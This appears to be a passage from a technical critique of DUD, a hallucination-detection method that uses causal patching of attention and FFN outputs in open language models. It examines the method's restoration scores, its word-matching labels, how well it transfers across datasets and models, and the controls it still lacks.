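Other processes could produce the same scores. Patrawala and colleagues found that in Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added, roughly in proportion to the amount added. Suppose that in the clean run the earlier layers add 3 to the logit of "Paris" and a late FFN subtracts 1. In the corrupted run the earlier layers add only 1 and the FFN subtracts 0.3, so the logit is 0.7. Restoring the FFN's clean output subtracts 1 instead, which lowers the logit to 0. The score is negative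 because the clean correction was the right size for a stronger signal, even though the FFN's memory has not failed. McGrath and colleagues likewise found that late FFNs often lower the logit of the model's top answer, so they could have negative scores even when they work normally.

DUD's scores are also harder to interpret when the model answers wrongly. DUD must score the answer the model gave, because the right answer isn't known when the detector is in use. Suppose the model misreads a passage and answers "Lyon", while one of its FFNs correctly recalls "Paris". Restoring that FFN may make "Lyon" less likely, which would give the FFN a negative score. Bu and colleagues describe low scores for late FFNs as a failure of parametric memory, but in this case the FFN would have recalled the right answer.

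A control could separate some of these explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends comparing a patch with one that inserts an unrelated state. For DUD, the experimenter could insert the same module's clean output from a different question. If this lowered the answer's probability by about as much as the original patch, the score would reflect a general sensitivity to mismatched inputs, close to what Bu and colleagues mean by fragility. Any difference between the two patches would show what the module contributes to that particular answer. Lu and colleagues found a large difference when they used such a control on a single expert in Qwen3.

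### Noise on the whole prompt

DUD borrows its three runs from causal tracing but changes almost every setting:

| | Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL | DUD |
|---|---|---|
| Where the noise goes | The subject's tokens | All input embeddings |
| Size of the noise | Three times the spread of the model's token embeddings | 0.15 for every model |
| Draws of noise | Ten | One |
| What a patch restores | Attention or FFN outputs of ten layers | One output in one layer |
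| Position in the prompt | A separate score for each token | No separate scores |
| Answer scored | The right answer | The model's own answer, right or wrong |

DUD adds noise to the instructions, the three worked examples, the question and any passage, so it can remove information about the task as well as the fact. When Meng and colleagues extended the noise to include the token after the subject, the pattern stayed the same but the effects shrank somewhat. They attributed the reduction to the model losing some of its ability to read the relation.

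A fixed noise level also makes models harder to compare. Meng and colleagues used 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX to match the size of each model's embeddings. If noise of 0.15 is large for one model and moderate for another, the same procedure will produce different total effects, and therefore different scores, even if the two models work alike.

Causal tracing used windows because single modules had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL. DUD's larger effects might come from the wider noise, the newer models or patches that are not limited to one token, but the experiments do not separate these possibilities. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda set aside large FFN effects in the first three layers because the first FFN strongly influences the output whatever the task. If the newer models behave similarly, DUD's early dips may be weak evidence of how those models process a passage.

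### Answers for which both modules deviate

To connect the scores with errors, Bu and colleagues sorted answers to SQuAD questions into four groups by their scores at layer 24. They set each module's threshold at the 75th percentile of the deviations among right answers, so a quarter of the right answers exceed each threshold.

The share of wrong answers rose from 16.8% when neither module exceeded its threshold to 72.0% when both did, a roughly thirteenfold increase in the odds of a wrong answer. Layer 24 is also where FFN scores best separated right from wrong answers for Llama on SQuAD, so it may be an especially favourable layer.

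This is good evidence that the scores carry information about errors, but weaker evidence for Bu and colleagues' explanation. They argue that uncertainty often comes from a conflict between memory and context, which methods that merge the two modules would miss. The highest reported error rate, 72.0%, occurs in the group where both modules deviate, so it comes from a shared disturbance. If conflict were the main cause, errors should be most common when only one module deviates, or when the two favour different answers.

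DUD also doesn't measure conflict directly, because it restores attention and the FFN separately. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), which studies how text that provides no evidence can worsen a model's answers, restores attention outputs, FFN outputs and both together in the middle third of the layers. Adding the joint restoration to DUD would show whether one module's effect depends on the other. This would take one more run per layer, or 98 runs instead of 66 for Llama.

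### Whether the two halves of the profile measure memory and context

Bu and colleagues treat attention scores as a measure of how the model routes context, and FFN scores as a measure of how it recalls facts. The layers where the scores dip fit this reading poorly. In GPT-2 XL, the effects of FFNs peaked in earlier layers than those of attention. DUD's profiles have the opposite order, with attention scores lowest near the input and FFN scores lowest near the output.

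The two methods measure different things and use different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Choe and colleagues also found strong early attention effects in Qwen. But an early attention score could reflect the model joining the pieces of a word, and a late FFN score could reflect it strengthening or suppressing an answer already in the residual stream. Without separate scores for each token, the profile cannot distinguish these processes from reading a passage or recalling a fact.

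The results for single layers provide a more direct test. Bu and colleagues measured how well each layer's score, by itself, ranked wrong answers above right ones. The table gives the highest AUROC for each module, with its layer in brackets:

| Model | Module | SQuAD | HaluEval | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attention | 0.688 (26) | 0.715 (26) | 0.735 (22) | 0.741 (26) |
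| Qwen2.5-7B | FFN | 0.661 (15) | 0.679 (15) | 0.679 (15) | 0.698 (15) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attention | 0.812 (15) | 0.833 (24) | 0.649 (24) | 0.702 (24) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FFN | 0.817 (24) | 0.864 (24) | 0.674 (24) | 0.717 (23) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Attention | 0.711 (38) | 0.654 (28) | 0.604 (39) | 0.651 (28) |
| Gemma 2 9B | FFN | 0.702 (20) | 0.648 (38) | 0.602 (21) | 0.613 (21) |

Attention gives the best single-layer signal on all four datasets in Qwen and Gemma, and the FFN does so on all four in Llama. Bu and colleagues conclude that different architectures may fail in different components. If attention scores measured the use of context and FFN scores measured memory, the better module would depend on the dataset instead, with attention doing best on SQuAD and HaluEval and FFNs on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

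The gap between the two modules is also small, at most 0.056 and only 0.002 in Gemma on TriviaQA. Each score is the best from 28 to 42 layers, so chance variation in one layer could decide some of these comparisons. The consistency across datasets suggests that the pattern is not just chance, but it doesn't justify the paper's statement that Llama relies exclusively on FFN signals. On HaluEval, attention and the FFN peak in the same layer of Llama, with AUROCs of 0.833 and 0.864. The matching layers suggest that both scores may reflect something they share, although Bu and colleagues describe this result as a clear separation in time between the modules.

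The results favor attention in Qwen and FFNs in Llama, which resembles the difference Choe and colleagues found in factual recall. But they found it in early layers, whereas the best attention scores here come from layers 22 to 26 of Qwen's 28, so the two results probably reflect different processes.

In a different kind of test, the choice of module also made little difference. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) added small random noise inside layers 20 to 32 of the chat version of Llama 2 7B to detect wrong answers to common-sense questions. The AUROC was 0.676 without noise, 0.700 with noise in the FFN outputs and 0.691 with noise in the attention outputs. Noise in either module helped, which would be surprising if each revealed a separate kind of error.

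### How ordinary confidence enters the score

The formula for the restoration score has a further consequence, which is not a finding of Bu and colleagues. Both modules' scores in every layer have the same denominator, the total effect, which depends on how confident the model was in its answer. In this invented example, a patch does the same damage to three answers and lowers their probability from 0.10 to 0.06:

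| Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Score | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −2.00 | −5.00 |

The second answer looks four times as fragile as the first only because the model gave it a lower probability at the start. This could explain part of the difference between right and wrong answers. If right answers had a clean probability of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.40, with everything else equal, the dips for wrong answers would be 2.7 times as deep, which is within the range that Bu and colleagues report.

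As expected, in their four groups on SQuAD, wrong answers in the stable group often had high output confidence, and right answers in the group where both modules deviated had low confidence. Bu and colleagues take this as evidence that output confidence misses errors that the internal scores reveal. But a small denominator raises both modules' scores at once, so it would also move low-confidence answers into the group where both deviate, whether those answers are right or wrong.

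However, the scores must contain information beyond the clean probability, at least in Llama. Perplexity, which is based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, detected Llama's errors on HaluEval with an AUROC of 0.572, compared with 0.864 for the FFN score at layer 24. In Gemma, perplexity did better than the best single restoration score on TriviaQA (0.754 against 0.604) and HotpotQA (0.704 against 0.651).

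Bu and colleagues also give two examples in which their probe disagrees with output confidence. The model wrongly answered "Japan" to a question about stick gymnastics with a probability of about 0.96, and the probe gave this answer a faithfulness score of 0.04. A correct answer about the "Land of Fish and Rice" had a probability of about 0.35 but an average faithfulness score of 0.72. These examples show that the probe does not just reproduce the clean probability, but two selected cases are not enough to tell how often the probe improves on it.

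Some of the extra information may come from the corrupted run. A probability cannot fall below zero, so the lowest possible score is

−P(corrupted) ÷ [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

An answer can score −0.5 only if it keeps at least a third of its clean probability after the noise. If the noise lowers an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.001, no patch can give it a score below about −0.001. The answer would look robust by the standard of Bu and colleagues, even though the noise removed almost all of its probability.

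Strongly negative scores may therefore partly identify answers the model would still give with little access to the prompt. These could include generic guesses, but should rarely include answers copied from a passage. Such scores would then be a useful warning sign, especially when the answer should come from a passage. Llama's best single-layer results are indeed better on the two datasets with passages than on the two without, but Qwen's are slightly worse.

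Medical researchers use the same ratio, which they call the proportion mediated, and have met similar problems. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, warns that the ratio has no meaningful interpretation when it is below zero or above one, and that it can be large even when the underlying effects are negligible. *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* reports an estimated total effect of −0.0019 and an indirect effect of −0.0033 for GGT, a liver enzyme. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives about 174%, but the study itself estimated the ratio at 38.1%, with a 95% interval from −65.6% to 77.1%.

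DUD has the same instability when noise barely changes an answer's probability. If the noise makes the answer more likely, the total effect is negative and every score changes sign. A score without a clear causal interpretation can still help a probe predict errors, but it is a poor basis for claims about which module failed.

One solution is to report the parts of the ratio separately. *LiMA*, a methods paper on how molecules mediate the effects of genes and other traits, recommends considering direct and indirect effects separately. *The Intrusion Pathway* prints the change in the model's logits beside its restoration ratios, so readers can see when a large ratio comes from a small change. It also measures logits instead of probabilities, so its measurements can fall below zero.

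Normalisation could also remove the shared denominator. Before training the probe, Bu and colleagues convert the profile to z-scores (subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation). If they do this across the 2L scores of each answer, the denominator, which is the total effect, cancels out when it is positive, because dividing every score by the same positive number does not change the z-scores. If they standardise each module's score across answers, which is more common, the denominator remains. Their formula could mean either. In both cases, the profiles contain the denominator before normalisation.

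A control probe given only two numbers per answer, the average probabilities in the clean and corrupted runs, would show how much the 64 patched runs add. None of the methods that Bu and colleagues compare with DUD uses the corrupted probability. If this control probe did nearly as well as one given the full profile, the signal would come mostly from the answer's confidence and its sensitivity to noise, and most of the computation would be unnecessary. If the full profile did much better, the scores for separate modules would have to be adding information.

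## Predicting errors within and across datasets

DUD's last step is to predict from an answer's profile whether the answer is wrong. For this, Bu and colleagues train a small neural network with three hidden layers and roughly 20,000 weights. It predicts errors well on new questions from the dataset it was trained on. On other datasets, its performance drops more than the paper's summary suggests but is still much better than chance.

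### The data and the competing methods

The researchers used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, although they also call the first one Llama 3 8B. Each model answered 10,000 questions from each dataset in at most 32 tokens. They had a passage to read for SQuAD and HaluEval, but answered TriviaQA and HotpotQA from memory. For each model and dataset, the researchers trained a probe on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

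They compared DUD with eight other methods. One is semantic entropy, which needs no training. The model answers the same question several times, and the method groups the answers by meaning and computes

Semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each meaning. If every answer names Paris, in whatever wording, the entropy is 0. If half name Paris and half name Lyon, it is 0.69, and ten equally likely cities give 2.30.

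SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trains a neural network on the hidden state of a chosen layer. The semantic entropy probe (SEP) also uses hidden states, but to predict semantic entropy, which avoids the repeated sampling needed to compute it directly.

The closest competitor is the ICR Probe, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ICR Probe*. It needs no noise or patching and computes one score for each layer in three steps:

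1. Average the layer's attention weights over all heads, to see which tokens it attends to.
2. Take the layer's whole update, attention and FFN outputs together, and measure how strongly it points towards the vector of each of those tokens.
3. Compare the two patterns over the 20 tokens with the most attention, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Zhang and colleagues take a low score to mean that attention drives the update and a high score to mean that the FFN does, but their ablation suggests that much of the signal has another source. When they replaced the attention weights with equal weights for all tokens, the AUROC for Gemma 2 on HaluEval fell only from 0.844 to 0.799. The score then measures how evenly the update spreads over the tokens, whichever module produced it.

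### Accuracy and calibration

DUD had the highest AUROC for every model and dataset:

| Model | Method | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy | 0.775 | 0.704 | 0.714 | 0.736 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.733 | 0.701 | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| | ICR Probe | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.814 | 0.756 |
| | DUD | 0.949 | 0.896 | 0.858 | 0.803 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.729 | 0.700 | 0.714 | 0.725 |
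| | SAPLMA | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.751 | 0.815 |
| | ICR Probe | 0.814 | 0.720 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| | DUD | 0.864 | 0.820 | 0.844 | 0.825 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Semantic entropy | 0.775 | 0.748 | 0.736 | 0.748 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.702 | 0.820 | 0.776 |
| | ICR Probe | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| | DUD | 0.875 | 0.822 | 0.860 | 0.820 |

DUD's lead over the best of its eight competitors ranges from 0.001 (Gemma on SQuAD) to 0.169 (Llama on HaluEval), and it is below 0.05 in eight of the twelve cases. DUD also requires more computation, with 66 runs per answer for Llama compared with one for the ICR Probe.

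Semantic entropy does better on the two datasets with passages than the results of Hajji and colleagues might suggest. They found that it generally fails to detect answers that contradict the prompt, but they used passages that contradict known facts or themselves, or that lack the answer. Wrong answers to ordinary reading questions may more often be guesses that change from sample to sample, which semantic entropy can detect.

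Bu and colleagues cite Llama's high scores to suggest that stronger models have clearer internal signs of correctness. Their results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 do not support this. On HaluEval, the AUROC was 0.921 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.864 for the 7-billion and 0.887 for the 14-billion.

They report calibration for Qwen2.5-7B. These are the expected calibration errors, where lower is better:

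| Method | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 0.143 | 0.154 | 0.098 | 0.102 |
| SAPLMA | 0.100 | 0.158 | 0.068 | 0.044 |
| ICR Probe | 0.080 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.066 |
| DUD | 0.043 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.029 |

DUD is best on all four, although the paper's text exaggerates one comparison. On HotpotQA, the text gives errors of 0.288 for SEP and 0.168 for SAPLMA, while the table gives 0.098 and 0.068.

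A probe can have a low calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If 30% of a model's answers are wrong, a probe that assigns every answer a 30% chance of being wrong is almost perfectly calibrated but gives every answer the same score. DUD has both low calibration errors and AUROCs above 0.82 on Qwen, so its scores do help separate right answers from wrong ones. But its calibration may not carry over to a dataset with a different error rate, even if its ranking of answers does.

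### What separating the modules adds

Bu and colleagues attribute DUD's lead over the ICR Probe to its separate scores for attention and the FFN. But unlike the ICR Probe, DUD also adds noise and patches the model, and it uses twice as many numbers. A closer control would restore both modules of a layer together and train a probe on the resulting L scores, one per layer.

Their ablation on Llama is more informative. They trained probes on only the attention scores or only the FFN scores:

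| Scores used | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.914 | 0.835 | 0.793 | 0.739 |
| FFN only | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.787 | 0.745 |
| Both | 0.949 | 0.896 | 0.858 | 0.803 |

Using both modules' scores improves on the better single module by 0.034 to 0.065 on every dataset. On HaluEval and SQuAD, either module alone beats the ICR Probe by a wide margin with the same number of inputs, so separating the modules cannot be the main reason for DUD's lead there. On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the ICR Probe beats both single-module versions, and DUD beats it only with both sets of scores.

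The better module does not depend on whether the dataset supplies a passage, as was also the case for single-layer scores. Attention does slightly better on HaluEval and HotpotQA, and the FFN does slightly better on SQuAD and TriviaQA, with no difference above 0.018. The ablation therefore does not support the idea that one set of scores measures context and the other memory.

The gain from combining attention and FFN scores could also arise if both were noisy measurements of the same thing. DUD uses a single draw of noise, so each score contains some random error, which a second set of scores would help average out. One could test this by training a probe on attention scores from two different draws of noise. If that probe did as well as the one trained on both attention and FFN scores, the FFN scores would add no information specific to the FFN.

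Bu and colleagues also removed a third of the layers at a time. On HaluEval, removing layers 1 to 10 reduced the AUROC most, to 0.851, and they take this as a sign that errors on long passages start when the early layers encode the passages. But removing the same layers also caused the largest drop on TriviaQA (0.803 to 0.716), which has no passages, while on SQuAD the last third mattered most. The probe evidently uses layers throughout the network, but these results do not show that the early layers handle reading and the late ones handle recall.

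In their work on the ICR Probe, Zhang and colleagues divide the layers of Qwen2.5 differently again. They interpret their scores as showing that attention drives the updates in layers 0 to 3, the FFN in the middle layers, and attention again after layer 21. Bu and colleagues, by contrast, associate the late layers mainly with memory failures in the FFN. The methods measure different quantities, so both sets of scores can be correct, but at least one of the interpretations is probably too simple.

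### Labels based on matching words

All of these results depend on how the researchers decide which answers are wrong. They use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), and combines the two into an F1 score. An answer counts as right if it scores at least 0.5. This can fail in both directions, as these invented examples show:

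| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | 1.00 | Right |
| Paris | The capital is Paris | 0.40 | Wrong |
| John F. Kennedy | Robert F. Kennedy | 0.67 | Right |

Bu and colleagues checked on Qwen whether their results depend on this choice. They tried thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, exact matches, and BERTScore, which compares the vectors of words instead of their spelling. DUD outperformed SEP, SAPLMA and the ICR Probe on all four datasets every time, with AUROCs between 0.761 and 0.897. But all these labels measure similarity to a reference text, and no person or other model judged whether the answers were true.

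*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines how much such labels can distort the evaluation of error detectors. Three annotators judged 200 answers by Mistral 7B. ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.3, had an agreement score of 0.14 with the annotators, while a GPT-4o-mini judge had 0.72. These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary answers, because the sample was deliberately chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed.

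When the study replaced ROUGE-L labels with the judge's, most detectors did worse. Perplexity's AUROC fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. This is a 31% drop relative to the original AUROC. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, perplexity did better with the judge's labels (0.789 instead of 0.733).

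The problem is probably smaller for DUD, because Bu and colleagues show the model three worked examples and DUD's answers stop at 32 tokens. In *The Illusion of Progress*, examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between the two kinds of label, especially for Llama, and answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whatever they contained.

Length can still help predict errors when answers are shorter. Even with the judge's labels, the average length of several sampled answers predicted Mistral's errors with a mean AUROC of 0.713, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy. DUD's scores could also reflect length. The later tokens of a long answer are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, so noise in the prompt hardly affects them and the average total effect shrinks. Bu and colleagues do not compare DUD with length as a predictor.

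A test set cannot reveal a fault in the training labels if its own labels have the same fault. *Grounding Probes* (2026) acknowledges that its training and test data share one annotation convention, so a good score cannot show whether the probe detects unsupported text or has only learned the convention. More recent evaluations avoid word matching. *DRIFT* (2026) calls word-matching labels unreliable and uses GPT-4o as a judge. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o-mini to label answers for 16 detectors on 17 datasets.

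### Moving DUD to another dataset

A probe that has learned patterns specific to one dataset should do worse on another. Bu and colleagues report that DUD's performance drops by less than 5% when it is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, compared with 15–20% for competing methods. On Llama, a DUD probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on SQuAD, only 0.028 below the 0.896 scored by a probe trained on SQuAD itself. They report 0.613 for the ICR Probe.

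The results for the other two models are less favourable. In each cell, the first number is for Qwen and the second for Gemma:

| Trained on | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.864 / 0.875 | 0.806 / 0.794 | 0.833 / 0.767 | 0.769 / 0.766 |
| SQuAD | 0.827 / 0.757 | 0.820 / 0.822 | 0.828 / 0.744 | 0.765 / 0.756 |
| HotpotQA | 0.786 / 0.776 | 0.753 / 0.775 | 0.844 / 0.860 | 0.787 / 0.763 |
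| TriviaQA | 0.754 / 0.799 | 0.718 / 0.763 | 0.829 / 0.774 | 0.825 / 0.820 |

The transfer loss is how much lower a probe scores on a dataset than the probe trained on that dataset. For Qwen, the loss from TriviaQA to SQuAD is 0.102 (0.718 against 0.820). For Gemma, the loss from SQuAD to HaluEval is 0.118 (0.757 against 0.875). The loss exceeds 0.05 in 16 of the 24 transfers and averages 0.050 for Qwen and 0.075 for Gemma.

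The text also misreports one result from the table. A Qwen probe trained on HotpotQA reached 0.787 on TriviaQA, but the text gives 0.829, which is the result for a probe trained on TriviaQA and tested on HotpotQA.

Even so, no transfer in the table falls below 0.718. DUD clearly learns something that these four datasets share.

Its advantage over the ICR Probe is smaller than the Llama example suggests. The ICR Probe's score of 0.613 matches one that Zhang and colleagues had published for Llama 3 8B. Bu and colleagues may have taken it from there, and if so, the comparison might involve two different versions of Llama. The score is also one of the ICR Probe's worst, with the second-largest loss among its twelve transfers on Llama 3 8B.

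On Gemma, Zhang and colleagues report average losses of 8.6% for the ICR Probe, 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for SEP, well below the 15–20% that Bu and colleagues mention. DUD's average on Gemma falls from 0.844 to 0.769, a loss of 8.9%, so it starts slightly higher than the ICR Probe but loses about as much. On Qwen, DUD averages 0.788 across transfers and the ICR Probe 0.714, a clear advantage for DUD if the two studies are comparable. From TriviaQA to HaluEval, however, the ICR Probe reached 0.758 and DUD 0.754.

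Transfer between datasets also tests whether the profile distinguishes failures of memory from failures to use context. If it does, a probe should transfer best between datasets that both supply a passage or both lack one. In Qwen, probes transfer well between HaluEval and SQuAD, which both supply passages, but a probe trained on HaluEval transfers even better to HotpotQA, which has none. In Gemma, the largest transfer loss is between HaluEval and SQuAD.

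### How other error probes transfer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained linear probes on hidden states for ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and tests of common sense, and tested each probe on the other nine. Most transfers had an AUROC above 0.5, but this is a weak result because the researchers also counted reversed rankings as successes. An AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7, so no score could fall below 0.5.

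They then compared each transferred probe with a method that needs no hidden states or training, which takes the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. The probes rarely did better, so the model's output already provided much of what seemed to be a general signal of truth. The exceptions were mostly transfers between similar tasks. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about films, which all test factual recall, and among several tests of common sense.

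DUD's four datasets resemble that favourable case because they all contain English questions with short factual answers. Good transfer among them is therefore weak evidence of transfer to summaries, arithmetic, code or long answers.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found much larger losses. They trained or tuned detectors for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a dataset of responses based on supplied text, and tested them on SQuAD. SAPLMA scored 0.552, logistic regression on hidden states 0.514 and ReDeEP 0.516, all close to chance.

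They also showed that a detector can score well without detecting errors. RAGTruth mixes three tasks. In one of them, writing text from structured data, 86% of Llama 2 7B's responses contain errors. A rule that flags every response to that task and no others has an AUROC of 0.712 on the whole dataset, close to SAPLMA's 0.704 and ReDeEP's 0.746. Within single tasks, one version of ReDeEP reached only 0.40 to 0.64. Bu and colleagues avoid this problem by training and testing on one dataset at a time, but the questions within a dataset can still differ in type, length and difficulty.

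In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such shortcuts from the training data. They added the word "True" or "False" after the model's answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Each combination of right or wrong answer and "True" or "False" occurred equally often, so the length or vagueness of an answer alone gave no clue to the correct output.

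The new probes, trained on TriviaQA for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval without its passages and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. Ordinary probes for right and wrong answers did better on TriviaQA in two of the three models but worse in five of the six transfers to the other datasets. For Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary probe scored 0.769 on TriviaQA and 0.654 on HaluEval, while the new probe scored 0.759 and 0.745.

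This is consistent with ordinary probes partly learning features of answers that happen to accompany errors in one dataset. But the two kinds of probe also use activations from different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. DUD uses the ordinary kind of label, and this method could test how much DUD relies on such features.

Other recent results confirm that transfer depends on the model and on the pair of datasets. Like DUD, the detector in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measures how a model responds to disturbances. When moved from TriviaQA to DROP, a reading test, it reached 0.85 for Mistral and 0.71 for Qwen. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector trained on PsiloQA reached 0.744 on RAGTruth, but one trained on RAGTruth reached only 0.634 on PsiloQA. The paper attributes this difference to PsiloQA having about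 three times as many tokens marked as errors, despite having fewer examples.

Detectors trained on several datasets do not always transfer to a new one. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two datasets and tested them on a third, and neither its own method nor a linear probe transferred robustly. Transfer is much easier when only the prompt changes. In *HACK* (2025), probes for Llama 3.1 8B stayed within 5% of their usual performance under new kinds of prompt, as long as the questions still came from TriviaQA.

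*OpenHalDet* gives all its detectors the same prompts, answers and labels, which removes many of these differences between studies. Li and colleagues conclude that access to a model's internal states raises the best achievable performance but does not guarantee robust gains. They found that the ranking of detectors depends on the task and the model, and that collecting the evidence often takes most of the computation. DUD would be an extreme case, because it needs dozens of runs to produce a profile that a tiny network then classifies.

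### Moving a probe to another model

Bu and colleagues call one part of their analysis "cross-model generalization", but they train a new probe for each model. They could not reuse the same probe directly because a profile has 56 numbers for Qwen, 64 for Llama and 84 for Gemma. Even if two models had the same number of layers, a score at layer 20 might not mean the same thing in both.

Hidden-state probes transfer poorly from one model to another. *CHORD* (2026) tested SEP, SAPLMA and a third method on three models of about 8 billion parameters whose hidden states have the same number of dimensions. All three methods worked well on the model they were trained on, but their performance fell close to chance on the others.

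*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports strong generalisation between models, but its probe uses the activations of one model as it processes text written by another. The probe can therefore detect errors in the text that have nothing to do with how the writing model's components worked. DUD could also be run this way, with Llama scoring Qwen's answers. If Llama's scores predicted Qwen's errors nearly as well as Qwen's own profile does, there would be much less support for the claim that the profile shows which module failed while Qwen was answering.

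### Controls that DUD still needs

The most important missing control is still a probe trained only on the clean probability and the total effect. Orgad and colleagues' results make this control necessary for transfer too, because low output confidence accompanies errors in many datasets. If this probe transferred from TriviaQA to SQuAD as well as DUD does, we would not need shared patterns in attention and the FFNs to explain the transfer.

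The output-based methods compared with DUD may also be too weak. Orgad and colleagues predicted errors by the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.66 when they averaged the logits of the whole response, and 0.79 when they used the lowest logit within the answer. DUD reached 0.803 on TriviaQA with Llama, against 0.724 for perplexity. The prompts and labels differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but DUD's comparison should include the lowest logit.

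The second missing control is a different kind of corruption. Noise changed the apparent importance of components in GPT-2 XL, and DUD adds noise to the entire prompt. The experimenter could instead replace the subject of a TriviaQA question with another of the same type and length, or change the relevant fact in a SQuAD passage, while leaving the instructions and examples intact. The restoration scores would then measure how much each module restores the information that differs between the two prompts. If the scores still predicted errors, the explanation in terms of recall and reading would become more plausible. If not, the original signal probably came from the model's general sensitivity to noise.

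For 10,000 varied questions, matched prompts are harder to produce than random noise, and some pairs would fail. When a model gives the same answer to both prompts, the total effect is close to zero and the score becomes unstable. This may be common among wrong answers, since a model that knows neither subject may make the same guess for both. The experimenter would need to report these pairs separately, because excluding them would remove many of the errors that the probe is supposed to find.
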